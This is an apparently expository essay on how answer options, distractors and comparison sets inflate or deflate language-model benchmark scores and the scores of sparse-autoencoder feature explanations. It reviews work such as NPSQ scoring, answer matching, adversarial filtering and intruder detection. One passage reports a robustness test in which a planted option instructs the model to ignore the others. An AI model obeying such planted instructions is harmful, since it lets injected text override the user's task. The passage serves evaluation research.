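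One of their examples has the options soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might pick the soda can because it is the only drink, or because the other three are hard to dispose of, which suggests the question is probably about recycling. The test would flag the item only in the first case.

The researchers compared the model judges with human annotators on 271 items. GPT-5 agreed with the annotators on 82%, while calling every item sound would have matched them on 64%. But the annotators judged only whether the guessed question matched the real one, so their labels can't confirm that a shortcut produced the right answer.

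Lucky guesses are a bigger problem. If three models picked at random from four options, at least two would be right 16% of the time, usually after guessing the wrong question. Among the 12 benchmarks the paper audited, the highest shortcut rate it singles out is 21%. That is not far above what luck could produce, though real models don't guess at random. Memory can also pass for skill in this test, because a model that remembers an item will "guess" its question correctly. The toolkit separately checks for this by searching for each item online, and it found 47% of TruthfulQA there.

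### Scoring only what the question adds

Another approach is to leave the benchmark alone and change how it is scored. A language model assigns a probability to each option, and the usual method counts the most probable one as its answer. Cho, So and Lee (2026), in *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, compare that probability with the one the model assigns when the question is missing. Their score for an option x, called Normalized Probability Shift by the Question (NPSQ), is

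NPSQ(x) = (log P(x | Q, C) − log P(x | C)) / (−log P(x | C)),

where Q is the question and C is the list of options. It is 0 if the question makes no difference to the option's probability and 1 if the question makes the option certain. The option with the highest NPSQ counts as the model's answer.

Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 50% and option B 10% without the question. Adding the question leaves A at 50% but raises B to 40%. The usual method picks A because it has the higher probability. The new method picks B because its NPSQ is 0.60, while A's is 0.

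Cho and colleagues tested NPSQ by replacing one distractor in each question with an absurd one. In the first test, the prompt did not list the options, and the usual method compared how probable each was as a continuation of the question. When one of the HellaSwag options was "Hello, everyone.", Llama-3.1-8B chose it 93% of the time under the usual method, because the phrase is very common, and less than 0.2% of the time with NPSQ. In another test, the prompt listed the options, and the planted one was an instruction to ignore the others. This changed 27% of the answers on MMLU under the usual method and 10% with NPSQ.

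The method resists planted options, but it can mark a model wrong even when the model strongly favors the right answer. Suppose a model infers the right answer from the options alone and gives it 90%, then 92% once the question is added, while a distractor rises from 1% to 5%. The NPSQ is 0.21 for the right answer and 0.35 for the distractor, so the distractor counts as the model's answer despite its 5% probability. NPSQ penalizes everything a model gets from the options, including what it gets by sound reasoning. It also requires the model's probabilities, which many commercial systems don't provide.

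Their results show that preferences for certain options can also lower a score. When the options were listed, Llama's preferences among them determined about 24% of its MMLU answers, and more of those answers were right (14% of all answers) than wrong (10%). Without the list, preferences determined about half the answers, and most of those were wrong.

### Working backwards from the options

Options also help a test-taker who has read the question. Someone multiplying 387 by 46 can see that the product must end in 2, because 7 × 6 = 42. If only one option ends in 2, they can choose it without finishing the multiplication. Someone who can't solve an equation can still substitute each option into it and see which one works. A blind baseline doesn't detect either shortcut, because both require the question and the baseline is run without it.

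In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) measured how much answer options help by giving 25 models questions from 15 benchmarks in several formats. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) scored 20 to 30 points higher when they saw four options before reasoning than when they had to write the answer without options. The gap was larger for models trained to reason at length.

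Guessing explains part of this. A model that can answer 60% of the questions without options and guesses on the rest should score 60% + 40% × 1/4 = 70% with four options. Many of the reasoning models score higher than this. Models can also make a small error and then pick the option closest to their own answer, but this accounted for only about 23% of the questions that reasoning models got right with options and wrong without.

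Raman and colleagues also tested a format in which the models reasoned before seeing the options. They counted a question as solved if the model got it right either in this format or in free text. Even against this generous count, the three largest models without special training in reasoning did better when they saw the options from the start, so the options must have helped them while they were working on the problem. Multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to free-text performance when the models reasoned only before seeing the options.

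Some of the 20 to 30 points could come from harsh marking. A program extracted the free answers and compared them with the reference, so it could mark a correct answer wrong if the form was unexpected. But Chandak and colleagues found a similar gap with a more tolerant method. They used questions from GPQA Diamond, a very hard science test with four options per question. Without the options, accuracy fell by more than 20 points, and the best model tested scored 60%. Guessing would account for about 10 points of that drop.

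### Recognizing an answer and producing it

The gap between choosing an answer and writing one also matters when developers check that a modified model still works. Pruning, for example, deletes the connections that seem to matter least so that the model needs less computation. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed half the connections from Qwen3-8B and tested it on questions in nine languages before and after. When the model had to write a short answer, it lost 21% of the accuracy it could have lost. The loss was 10% when it wrote an answer with four candidates in the prompt, and 5% when it chose among the four.

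Of the Swahili questions that the original model could answer both by choosing an option and by writing the answer itself, the pruned model could still choose the right answer but no longer write it in 39% of cases, compared with 12% in English. The first word or word piece of the lost answer typically ranked third or fourth among everything the model might write next, and it has to rank first for the model to write it. When the researchers let the pruned model try ten times, the right answer turned up almost as often as before pruning (56.3% of questions against 57.0%).

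Wen and colleagues conclude that pruning demotes answers more than it erases them, and that multiple-choice tests don't detect the damage. This is probably right, but the result can be explained without assuming separate abilities for recognizing and producing answers. Writing an answer is like choosing from a very long list, and a small loss of sensitivity (d′) lowers accuracy more when the list is long. Pruning lowered average multiple-choice accuracy from 90.0% to 86.8%, which corresponds to a drop in d′ from 2.45 to 2.24. The original model wrote the right answer 46.9% of the time, the accuracy expected if it were choosing from about 115 options. With the same number of options, the lower d′ predicts 39% accuracy, close to the pruned model's 37.8%. The match may be partly luck, and this account doesn't explain the smaller Qwen models, in which pruning hurt multiple-choice performance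 at least as much as written answers.

The distractors were right answers to other questions in the same language and may have been too easy, so the researchers repeated the test with the three that shared the most letter sequences with the right answer. These harder distractors lowered accuracy by about 5 points both before and after pruning. The share of answers that the pruned model could only choose barely changed, from 27.2% to 26.5%.

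But these distractors were hard only in their spelling. Each prompt included a passage that contained the right answer but usually not the distractors, which were answers to other questions. A model could do well by choosing the option that appeared in the passage. Other names and dates from the same passage would have been a much better test of whether the model still understood the question.

The written answers were also marked strictly. When asked when the Azores were discovered, the original model correctly wrote "Around 1427". The pruned model wrote "the 15th century", which was marked wrong although it includes 1427. In Swahili, adding one worked example to the prompt reduced the loss from pruning from 23.5 points to 5.5. Some of the answers marked wrong after pruning may therefore have been in the wrong style or not precise enough.

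### Marking free answers against a reference

Testers can remove the options, but the answers are then harder to mark because the same answer can be written in many ways. In *answer matching*, the model answers without seeing any options, and a second model checks whether the response means the same as a reference answer. Chandak and colleagues found that answer matching agreed almost perfectly with rule-based marking on mathematics. They also compared it with human marking of 800 responses on each of MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. Even small recent models, used as the second model, agreed with the human markers almost as well as the markers agreed with each other.

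Access to the reference answer accounts for most of the difference in how well models judge whether a response is right. On the mathematics problems, DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.98 on the agreement scale with the reference and 0.72 without it. On the other two benchmarks, more than 80% of the errors strong models made without a reference came from accepting wrong answers as right.

A less drastic change is to keep the options but show them one at a time and ask whether each is correct, so that the model can't look for the odd one out. On the mathematics problems, this gave an accuracy of about 50%, close to the true figure of 52%. But many of the individual marks were wrong, and their agreement with the true marks, problem by problem, was only 0.43.

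Testing 17 models with answer matching cost no more than testing them with multiple choice, even with a large model marking the answers. Models write longer responses when they have options, because they often solve the problem first and then, if their answer isn't listed, start again or go through the options one by one.

The main drawback is that requiring a single right answer shrank the two benchmarks by more than half and shifted the mix towards science and mathematics, so results on the remaining questions support a narrower claim. The method also doesn't suit tasks with many good answers, such as translation or summarizing. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could fool the marker by giving several answers or a vague one. They suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores, so that readers can be suspicious of a model that does well only with the marker.

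Removing the distractors also removes information about how precise an answer has to be. The options 1341, 1427 and 1492 make it clear that the Azores question asks for a year. Without them, the marker has to decide whether "the 15th century" is good enough, and a strict marker and a lenient one will give the same model different scores.

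## Distractors that make a score too low

Testers can make a score too low in three main ways. They may include a distractor that is also correct. They may keep distractors because a particular model chose them, which disadvantages that model. Or they may use a format, such as one with a "none of the above" option, that requires a skill the claim doesn't cover.

### Options that are also right

The claim that a model can answer a set of questions is about telling right answers from wrong ones, so a second right answer doesn't belong in the comparison set. Suppose 10% of the questions in a test have two defensible answers, but the key accepts only one. A perfect test-taker gets the other 90% right and can only guess which answer the key accepts on the rest, so its expected score is

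0.90 + 0.10 × 1/2 = 95%.

The ceiling would be 93% if those questions had three defensible answers each, and 90% if the answer key were wrong on them.

A low ceiling matters most for strong models. A model that answers 98% of the sound questions correctly, and always picks one of the two defensible answers on the flawed ones, scores 93.2% on this test. About three quarters of its answers marked wrong are then defensible.

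Some questions in HellaSwag, a benchmark that asks for the most plausible ending to a short description, have distractors that are also correct. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to check all 10,042 questions in the public validation set. It found more than one correct option in 8.0% of them and a wrong answer key in 1.1%. If each of the 8.0% has two correct options and no question has both problems, a model that always chooses a correct option, guessing when there are two, would score about 94.9%. It could score higher only by using clues to which option is in the key, such as signs that a machine wrote the other one. The percentages are approximate, although the language model agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other.

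Human checking removed distractors from HellaSwag that had made scores too low. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) reports that people at first scored only 60% on the questions based on video captions. Workers then flagged the machine-written endings that seemed realistic. The researchers replaced those endings and kept the descriptions on which workers agreed most. Human accuracy rose to 94%. The accuracy of the language model BERT-Large also rose, from 25.5% to 51.7%, so faulty questions had partly caused its original near-chance score.

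### Distractors chosen because a model fell for them

Those realistic endings came from *adversarial filtering*, which Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) introduced in *SWAG*, the predecessor of HellaSwag. They wanted to remove stylistic cues in the wrong endings that would let a model find the right one without understanding the description. The procedure has five steps.

1. A language model writes a large pool of wrong endings for each description (1,023 in SWAG).
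2. The researchers split the questions at random and train a classifier on one part to tell real endings from generated ones.
3. In the other part, they replace endings that the classifier easily rejects with ones from the pool that it finds more convincing.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 with new splits until the classifier's accuracy stops falling.
5. People check the endings that remain.

The classifier for SWAG combined four small models that used only stylistic cues. The best models of the time scored below 60% on the finished test, but BERT soon passed 86%, and it still scored 74.8% when given only the endings. HellaSwag therefore used BERT-Large as the classifier and a better language model, GPT, to write the endings. BERT-Large then scored 47.3%, compared with 95.6% for people.

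Signal detection theory shows why this can be unfair to the model used as the filter. Suppose a tester has 99 distractors and keeps the three that model A rates most plausible. Model A is right only if it rates the target above all three. Since these are its highest-rated distractors of the 99, its accuracy is the same as on a list of all 100 options, which is 68% with a d′ of 3. Model B has the same d′, but its noise is unrelated to A's. On average, B rates the three distractors no higher than three drawn at random, so it scores 96%, 28 points above A, although the two models are equally good. A model closely related to A, which shares some of its noise, would score in between.

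This is an extreme case, because some distractors are more plausible to every model, and filtering for those lowers all the scores. This seems to have happened with HellaSwag. One older model, which had scored 59% on SWAG, fell to 33.3%, and BERT-Large still had the highest score of the models tested, even though it had served as the filter. But BERT-Large was also the strongest model to begin with, so it could have kept the highest score even if the filtering lowered its score more than the others'.

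In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested directly for a penalty. They used each of 18 models in turn to filter four benchmarks, then ran all 18 on each filtered version. Their method removes questions that are easy for the filter and doesn't change the distractors, but it also selects on a model's errors. Stronger filters generally lowered all the models' scores. On a benchmark about whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80–90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after the strongest model had filtered it.

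When the filter and the tested model came from the same pretrained model, the tested model nearly always dropped several places in the ranking and never rose. Some movement is expected when filtering squeezes all the scores into a narrow range, but chance alone would have moved some models up. Similarly, RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance on a related benchmark whose questions people wrote to fool it, whereas a lack of knowledge alone would have left it at chance. These models are all small and old by current standards, but the statistical argument doesn't depend on their size.

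Phang and colleagues also found that stronger filters left more questions on which human annotators had disagreed. A question can remain after filtering because it is hard or ambiguous, or because its answer key is wrong, and the filter can't separate these cases.

The difficulty that filtering adds may also fade as models improve. In the HellaSwag audit by Chizhov and colleagues, 85.1% of the questions had wrong options with utterly implausible wording, such as car seat materials listed as "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl". These endings were hard for BERT-Large to rule out in 2019, but newer models can often reject them without the description. Qwen 2.5 32B scored about 84% with the description and 62% without it. Weak distractors can therefore raise a score on the same benchmark where second right answers lower it, and the total doesn't show the size of either effect.

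### "None of the above"

A test-taker can choose the best of four options just by comparing them. If "none of the above" is an option, they must also judge whether the best of the others is good enough. A witness at a police lineup must make the same judgement when the perpetrator may be absent.

*WiCkeD* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) replaced one randomly chosen option in each question of existing benchmarks with "None of the above", which became the correct answer whenever it replaced the correct option. Across 18 open models answering without written reasoning, average accuracy fell from 70.8% to 58.5%. The losses ranged from about 7 to 20 points and changed the models' ranking. Qwen2.5-7B went from 2 points behind the much larger Llama-3.1-70B to 12 points behind.

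We can estimate how much of this drop to expect from a test-taker whose knowledge stays the same. With four options, a d′ of 1.5 gives an accuracy of 70%. Suppose that in the new format the test-taker picks "None of the above" whenever the evidence for every other option is below some threshold. The best threshold, halfway between the average evidence for distractors and for targets, gives an accuracy of 63%. A test-taker who never picks "None of the above" scores 57%. The measured average of 58.5% is much closer to 57%, which suggests that the models' thresholds are badly placed. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks have different numbers of options and the researchers left some questions unchanged.

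Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, ran a harsher version in which "No Answer" replaced the right option in every question. They also ran the opposite test, keeping the right option and replacing all the distractors with names of cities. The table gives the average accuracy of three small open models, which had to answer with a single letter. (CommonsenseQA is a set of questions about everyday knowledge.)

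| Benchmark | Original options | Right answer replaced by "No Answer" | Distractors replaced by cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 91.4% | 40.8% | 99.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 83.4% | 32.4% | 99.1% |
| HellaSwag | 73.3% | 36.5% | 98.5% |
| MMLU | 60.2% | 17.1% | 98.6% |

On MMLU questions where the right answer was missing, the models scored worse than random guessing. They usually chose a wrong answer over "No Answer", even though they picked the right answer 60% of the time when it was an option.

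Whether the lower scores are deflated depends on the claim. If the claim is that a model knows school science, a bad threshold shouldn't count against it. If the claim is that a model can be trusted to notice when a list of diagnoses leaves out the right one, "none of the above" is a fair test and the ordinary format inflates the score. Written reasoning seems to help with this judgement. On a group of exam benchmarks, two models trained to reason lost only 2.0 and 2.5 points when they could write out their reasoning, and GPT-4o lost 3.9. (Formats that ask for every correct option add a similar demand.)

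Replacing an option with "None of the above" can also create faulty questions. About 20% of MMLU questions, for example, ask for the best answer rather than the only correct one. If the best answer is removed from such a question, the second best becomes a reasonable choice and "None of the above" is wrong. Elhady and colleagues trained a classifier that caught about 99% of these questions, and they left the ones it flagged unchanged.

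### Distractors written by people and by models

*Before Words, Beyond Speech* (Huynh, Bravo-Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) compares model-written distractors with human-written ones within the same questions. Its benchmark uses short videos of young children with other people. One type of question asks how someone responded to an action. The options are the right answer, one distractor written by a person, and two written by the model Qwen3-VL-32B.

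Seventeen models gave 7,645 wrong answers to 896 of these questions. They chose the human-written distractor in 22.1% of those answers and each generated distractor in 39.0% on average. Choosing among the distractors at random would have given 33.3% for each. Models from the Qwen family chose the human-written distractor in 21.0% of their errors, compared with 22.9% for the other models. If the Qwen models had recognized and avoided distractors written by a related model, they should have chosen the human-written one more often.

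Generated distractors could be more tempting because they are harder to rule out or because more of them are correct answers. Huynh and colleagues didn't establish that every distractor was wrong, and they didn't record how many they rejected in manual review. But their human raters scored 94.0% on a sample of 108 of these questions, while the models were wrong about half the time. Even if every human error came from a question with two right answers, and raters guessed between them, only about 12% of the questions would be faulty, so most of the models' errors must have another cause. The raters were already familiar with the tasks, so other people might score lower.

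In the second benchmark, the designers knew that some distractors were partly right. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can answer questions as a writer from a given setting between 1831 and 1930 would have. Before testing, people marked the strongest distractors as "partially valid". The researchers then measured how often each kind of distractor beat a model on the 346 hardest questions. A distractor won if the model gave it a higher probability than the authentic answer, or if a judge preferred it to the model's own written answer.

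| Kind of distractor | More probable than the authentic answer | Preferred to the model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Partially valid | 64% | 69% |
| Other model-written | 55% | 35% |
| Written by hand | 39% | 24% |
| From another historical source | 37% | 20% |

Most of the partially valid distractors also came from language models. As in the videos benchmark, model-written distractors lowered scores more than human-written ones did. Style probably explains part of the result in the first column, since a model trained mostly on modern text may assign a higher probability to modern prose than to an authentic sentence from 1860. Underwood and colleagues warn that models may be especially likely to choose distractors they wrote themselves, and excluded those distractors from these figures.

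Under ordinary marking, a model gets no credit for choosing a partially valid answer. For the hardest questions, the researchers instead have a judge compare the model's written answer with all the reference answers, authentic and wrong, and give partial credit according to where it ranks. This avoids capping scores too low without making the distractors easier, but it relies on the judge to assess what fits the period. The judge agreed with human readers on 69% of comparisons, about as often as the readers agreed with each other.

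### Strong distractors and faulty ones

A good test needs distractors that fool some experts, because otherwise it can't separate the very good from the merely good. A high error rate, even among experts, therefore doesn't prove that a question is faulty. But making the choice harder doesn't necessarily make the question more informative.

A distractor is faulty if the question gives no reason to reject it. One question in *Chronologic* asks how central the Indian nationalist historian Baman Das Basu would have said, in 1922, that the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. Basu gave the credit to Indians, but a distractor from an 1882 British colonial report credits Macaulay. An expert in a hurry might choose it but would accept the correction on rereading the question, so it is a strong distractor. If the question had not mentioned Basu, the colonial answer would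 have been defensible and the distractor faulty.

The pattern of answers can also help to distinguish a strong distractor from a faulty question. Better test-takers should choose a strong distractor less often. If the distractor is also right, even perfect test-takers will choose it about half the time, and if the key is wrong, better test-takers may choose it more often than weaker ones. These patterns only justify rechecking the question, because a misconception that is common in training text could also attract better models.

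The city-name test of Song and Park is another way to find questions worth checking. It replaces the distractors with Paris, Seoul and Tokyo, and if a model still rejects the keyed answer, the key may be wrong. The test flagged 30 of 4,000 questions. In 21 of them the cities had caused the problem, for instance because Paris is a correct answer to "Which of these is not part of an atom?". The other nine may have real faults, including one whose key calls the destruction of the ozone layer a biotic (living) factor. But the test is poorly suited to finding second right answers, because it removes them along with the other distractors. On 373 MMLU questions that experts had also checked, it found two of the nine flawed ones.

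A safer procedure is to check that distractors are wrong before choosing the hardest. For its Chinese questions, *HellaSwag-Pro* (2025) first screens out distractors that might be correct, and human annotators then pick the most confusing of the rest. The people who do the first check need to know the subject. Crowd workers can judge whether an ending to a video caption is realistic, but on a graduate-level chemistry question they might reject the best distractors because those sound right to them.

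## Testing explanations of a model's internal features

When researchers use an identification test to check an explanation of a feature, the distractors are texts that don't activate the feature. The score therefore depends on where they get those texts.

### How researchers find and explain features

Single units in a language model often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that describes the model's internal activity as a combination of a few features chosen from a very large set. Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024), in *Group-SAE*, give the standard form. If x is the list of numbers that represents the model's activity at one token, the autoencoder first computes the activation of every feature,

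f = σ(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e),

and then tries to rebuild x from those activations:

x̂ = W_d f + b_d.

The function σ sets negative values to 0 and, in some versions, all but the K largest values as well. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b to make x̂ as close to x as possible while keeping few features active. Each column of W_d is one feature's direction, and the matching entry of f is how active that feature is. Ghilardi and colleagues' autoencoders have 16 times as many features as x has numbers, with at most 128 active at once.

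This procedure doesn't reveal what any feature means. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline in which a language model, the explainer, writes the explanations. For each feature, the explainer is given 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each in which the feature was active, with the active tokens marked, and writes a short description of what the excerpts have in common.

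The explanation depends on which excerpts the explainer is given. When given the excerpts that activated one feature most strongly, the explainer wrote that the feature was about buffers that separate or protect things. When the excerpts were sampled from the whole range of activations, the explanation also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy, and the detection score (explained below) rose from 74% to 93%. For another feature, the wider sample hid a pattern about food that was clear in the strongest examples, and the score fell from 89% to 54%.

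### Detection, fuzzing and intruder detection

In *detection*, a scorer model reads the explanation and some texts, and predicts whether each text activates the feature. Paulo and colleagues use 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts per feature, shown five at a time. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in each text are marked, and the scorer judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. The usual score is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on right and wrong items, so guessing gives 50%. Both are yes/no tests because the scorer judges each text separately, but the wrong items still serve as distractors.

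*Intruder detection* doesn't require an explanation of the feature. A person or model sees five texts, four of which activate the feature, and picks the one that doesn't belong. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The non-activating text is the target here rather than a distractor, but the choice of text matters for the same reason as in the other two tests, because an intruder that resembles the other four texts is harder to find.

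### A feature for interest rates

Suppose a feature fires only on texts about interest rates, but the explainer describes it as "text about money", which is too broad. Suppose also that the scorer applies this explanation faithfully and answers yes to every text about money.

The scorer gets all the activating texts right, because texts about interest rates are about money. It gets a non-activating text wrong whenever that text is also about money. If q is the share of non-activating texts about money, the detection score is

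½ × 1 + ½ × (1 − q) = 1 − q/2.

The explanation "text about money" scores 98.5% against random text if 3% of random texts are about money. Against other financial text, such as articles about share prices and wages, it scores no better than guessing.

| Non-activating texts | "Text about money" | "Text about interest rates" |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 98.5% | 100% |
| Half random, half other financial text | 74% | 100% |
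| Other financial text | 50% | 100% |

With 100 random texts, the two explanations differ on about three. A scorer's ordinary mistakes could easily hide that difference, since the median detection score in Paulo and colleagues' main tests was about 74%.

Random texts are a fair sample of the text the model processes, but the 98.5% score still overstates how well the explanation predicts when the feature fires. Balanced accuracy treats activating and non-activating texts as equally common, while Paulo and colleagues note that most features are active in less than 0.1% of their data. If the interest-rate feature fires on 0.1% of texts, only about 3% of the texts that fit "text about money" activate it.

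Intruder detection has a similar weakness. Suppose a feature fires on an arbitrary selection of financial texts, with no narrower pattern. Anyone can pick out a recipe as the intruder, but if the intruder is another financial text, nobody can do better than the 20% expected from guessing.

Explanations of features can be too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that the public website Neuronpedia explains as web development instructions. Texts written from that explanation didn't activate the feature at all, but texts written from one that named the programming language Dart activated it strongly.

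### What published pipelines use as distractors

Paulo and colleagues use random non-activating text as distractors. They note that this can't show whether a feature activates on a word in general or only in a certain context, because the word will rarely appear in such text. They suggest taking distractors from texts that activate similar features, and cite earlier work in which many explanations failed to distinguish such features.

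One of their own examples shows how easy random distractors can be in fuzzing. The explanation "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters" scored 97%, because the scorer saw either marked links or marked text that was mostly not a link. When a model had to predict which parts of each link activated the feature, its predictions had a correlation of only 0.19 with the real activations. (This older method, called *simulation*, asks for the activation at every token.)

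In other pipelines, the distractors are activating texts with the wrong tokens marked. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes fuzzing in the 2024 version of Paulo and colleagues' delphi library as using 70 activating texts, 50 marked correctly and 20 incorrectly. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) mixes the two kinds of distractor. Half of its items are correctly marked, a quarter are activating texts with wrong marks, and a quarter are non-activating texts with random marks.

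These tests are all called fuzzing, but the same scorer can get very different results on them. For example, a scorer might have the correct explanation, "interest rates", but judge only the topic of each text and ignore the marks. It would score 100% if all the distractors were non-activating texts on other topics. It would score 75% on Kurochkin and colleagues' mixture, because it would wrongly accept the activating texts with bad marks, and 50% if all the distractors were activating texts with bad marks.

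Wrongly marked texts test whether an explanation locates the activation within a text. They are less useful for finding explanations that are too broad. For example, in a sentence about a bank raising interest rates on Thursday, the broad explanation "text about money" correctly rules out a mark on "Thursday". It fails only if the mark falls on a word like "bank".

Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even when the tests share a name. Other choices also make comparison harder. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the collection of texts, the random draw of examples, the explainer and the wording of the explanation, and compared their effects with that of the autoencoder's design. For detection on the larger of their two models, the collection of texts accounted for 50% of the variance in scores and the design for 11%. For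 simulation on the smaller model, the random draw accounted for 59% and the design for less than 7%.

Some of the effect of the texts may reflect real differences between them, since a feature can be clearer on encyclopedia articles than on computer code. This can't explain the effect of the random draw. The ten features with the best detection scores on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as two random selections would. The kind of distractor is another source of variation, but van der Ben and colleagues didn't test it. Their reporting checklist covers how researchers selected the activating examples but not how they selected the non-activating ones.

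### Marks that give the answer away

Even suitable distractors can be recognizable from how a pipeline cuts and marks them. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) measured a blind baseline for fuzzing by withholding the explanation. The study used tests stored on Neuronpedia for 500 random features of GPT-2 small, an early language model. The activating texts were 17-token windows, and in 91.3% of them the strongest activation was on the ninth token, the middle one.

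A rule that answers yes whenever the ninth token is marked scored 97.9%, while language models given the explanations averaged 83.8%. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the pipeline's code because Neuronpedia doesn't store them. If the marks in non-activating texts were at random positions instead, the ninth-token rule would score 88.0%. Another rule, based only on the number of marked tokens, scored 96.9% regardless of where the marks were. Non-activating texts had an average of 3.6 marks, compared with 1.9 in activating texts.

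Delphi's current default no longer centres the windows, but it always marks the same position in non-activating texts. A rule that rejects any text marked there scored 97.8%. Chen also found that delphi had shown the explainer 10 of each feature's 50 test examples, which could raise the scores as well.

None of this proves that the scorers used the cues. Each of three scorers accepted nine or ten of the 11 activating texts whose middle token was unmarked, and rejected all five non-activating texts whose middle token was marked. These are very few cases, though, and scores did rise somewhat on features where counting marks worked better. Chen also compared simulation scores for 49 features on the stored texts and on windows cut at random positions. The average fell from 0.478 on the stored texts to 0.331 on the random windows, but the features stayed in a similar order (rank correlation 0.73).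 Other differences between the two sets, such as text length, may explain part of the fall.

The scorer in that comparison did use the explanations, since its score on the randomly cut windows was 0.013 when Chen gave it explanations of the wrong features. Chen's results therefore give more reason to distrust the level of the published scores than the ranking of the features.

### Finding the intruder

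In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) developed intruder detection for sparse autoencoders because a low detection score for an explanation can mean either that the feature has no clear pattern or that the explainer missed it. They trained autoencoders on four layers of SmolLM2, a small language model with 135 million parameters.

Each trial used four texts from the same tenth of the feature's activation range, so that all four activated it about equally strongly. The intruder was a text that activated other features but not this one. The active tokens were marked in the four texts, as were a similar number of random tokens in the intruder.

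Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves and found the intruder 65% of the time, averaged over 56 features. With the most strongly activating texts, they got 78%. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet generally scored lower, but its scores for the 56 features correlated with theirs at 0.84. That correlation is high given that each human score comes from only about 10 to 20 trials and so has a standard error of 10 to 15 points.

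The agreement between the model and people is good evidence that a model can stand in for a person on this test. It is weaker evidence that either recognized what the feature responds to, because both saw the same marks. Randomly marked words often have nothing in common, and anyone might notice this without working out the pattern in the other texts.

Paulo and Belrose also tried a much harder intruder, a text that activates the same feature at a different strength. When four texts came from the strongest tenth of activations and the intruder came from the weakest tenth, Llama 3.1 70B found the intruder 51% of the time. With four weak texts and a strong intruder, it scored about 13%, which is below chance. The model may have taken the strong text as the clearest example of the pattern and picked a weak one instead. A feature can pass the test easily when the intruder doesn't activate it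 and still respond to somewhat different things at different strengths.

### The same test on a protein model

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, applied intruder detection to Boltz-1, a model that predicts the structure of proteins. In place of texts, they used stretches of 33 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 5,640 trials covering 141 features.

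They first made sure the marks didn't give away the intruder. Each activating stretch was centred on the feature's strongest activation. If they had placed the intruder's marks at random, a rule that picked the stretch with an unmarked centre would have found the intruder 80.4% of the time. They instead copied the pattern of marks from another stretch that activated the feature onto the intruder. A rule based only on the positions of the marks then scored 20.4%, almost exactly chance.

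A small cue remained because the intruder sometimes had an unusual number of marks. Picking the stretch with the most unusual number was correct 24.2% of the time, and Jedryszek and Crook estimate that this cue added about 3 points to the judge's overall accuracy of 34.3%.

In 329 trials (5.8%), the feature being tested was active somewhere in the intruder, so it was not really an intruder. This is the same kind of fault as a multiple-choice question with a second right answer. It made almost no difference to accuracy, which would have been 34.0% without those trials. However, the faulty trials were concentrated in features that fire often, and they made up 22 of the 24 trials for one feature.

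The larger problem was that the judge appeared to rely mainly on which amino acids were marked. A simple rule that compares only the marked amino acids scored 36.3%, slightly higher than the judge. Of the 17 features on which the judge scored at least 50%, 16 also passed under this rule. In the 150 trials where the intruder's most common marked amino acid matched that of the other four stretches, the judge scored 15.3%, no better than guessing. The prompt probably strengthened the judge's reliance on amino acid identity by telling it to consider that first.

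Some of these features respond to more than the amino acid. In a separate step, the model wrote descriptions such as "zinc coordination", which Jedryszek and Crook checked against known facts about the proteins. To test the part of a description about context, they compared the places where a feature fired with other places, all of which had the same amino acid. Of the 16 claims they could test this way, 11 held up.

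The comparison set also changed these results a lot. One feature fires on the amino acid histidine in a particular three-letter sequence. That site was 114 times as common where the feature fired as among histidines in general, but it would have been 4,516 times as common compared with all amino acids. A claim that another feature marks structural boundaries failed when the comparison was limited to the same amino acid. The paper recommends intruders matched on amino acid for testing whether a feature responds to context, much as other financial text would test the interest-rate explanation.

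A low score can also come from the test itself. On 20 features known to follow a single amino acid, the judge scored 17% when it could write only 16 tokens and 97% when it could write 512. Without these easy cases, Jedryszek and Crook might have concluded that the features had no pattern.

### Features that miss matching text

An explanation can also score well even if the feature fails to activate on many of the texts the explanation describes. Suppose the interest-rate feature activates on only half of all texts about interest rates. The explanation "text about interest rates" would still score almost 100% on detection against random text. The activating texts all fit the explanation, and texts about interest rates that don't activate the feature are too rare to appear among the distractors.

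Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for this by generating the missing texts. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 excerpts that activated a feature and asked for ten new texts like them. *Feature sensitivity* is the share of the new texts that activate the feature (it is unrelated to d′). They left the feature's explanation out of the prompt so that a bad explanation couldn't lower the feature's score.

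The study started with 10,000 features from an autoencoder with a million features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B, and kept the 2,061 that fired often enough and still fired on shortened excerpts. Of these features, 1,347 had explanations that scored at least 90%. But 82 of the 1,347 fired on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 fired on no more than a fifth.

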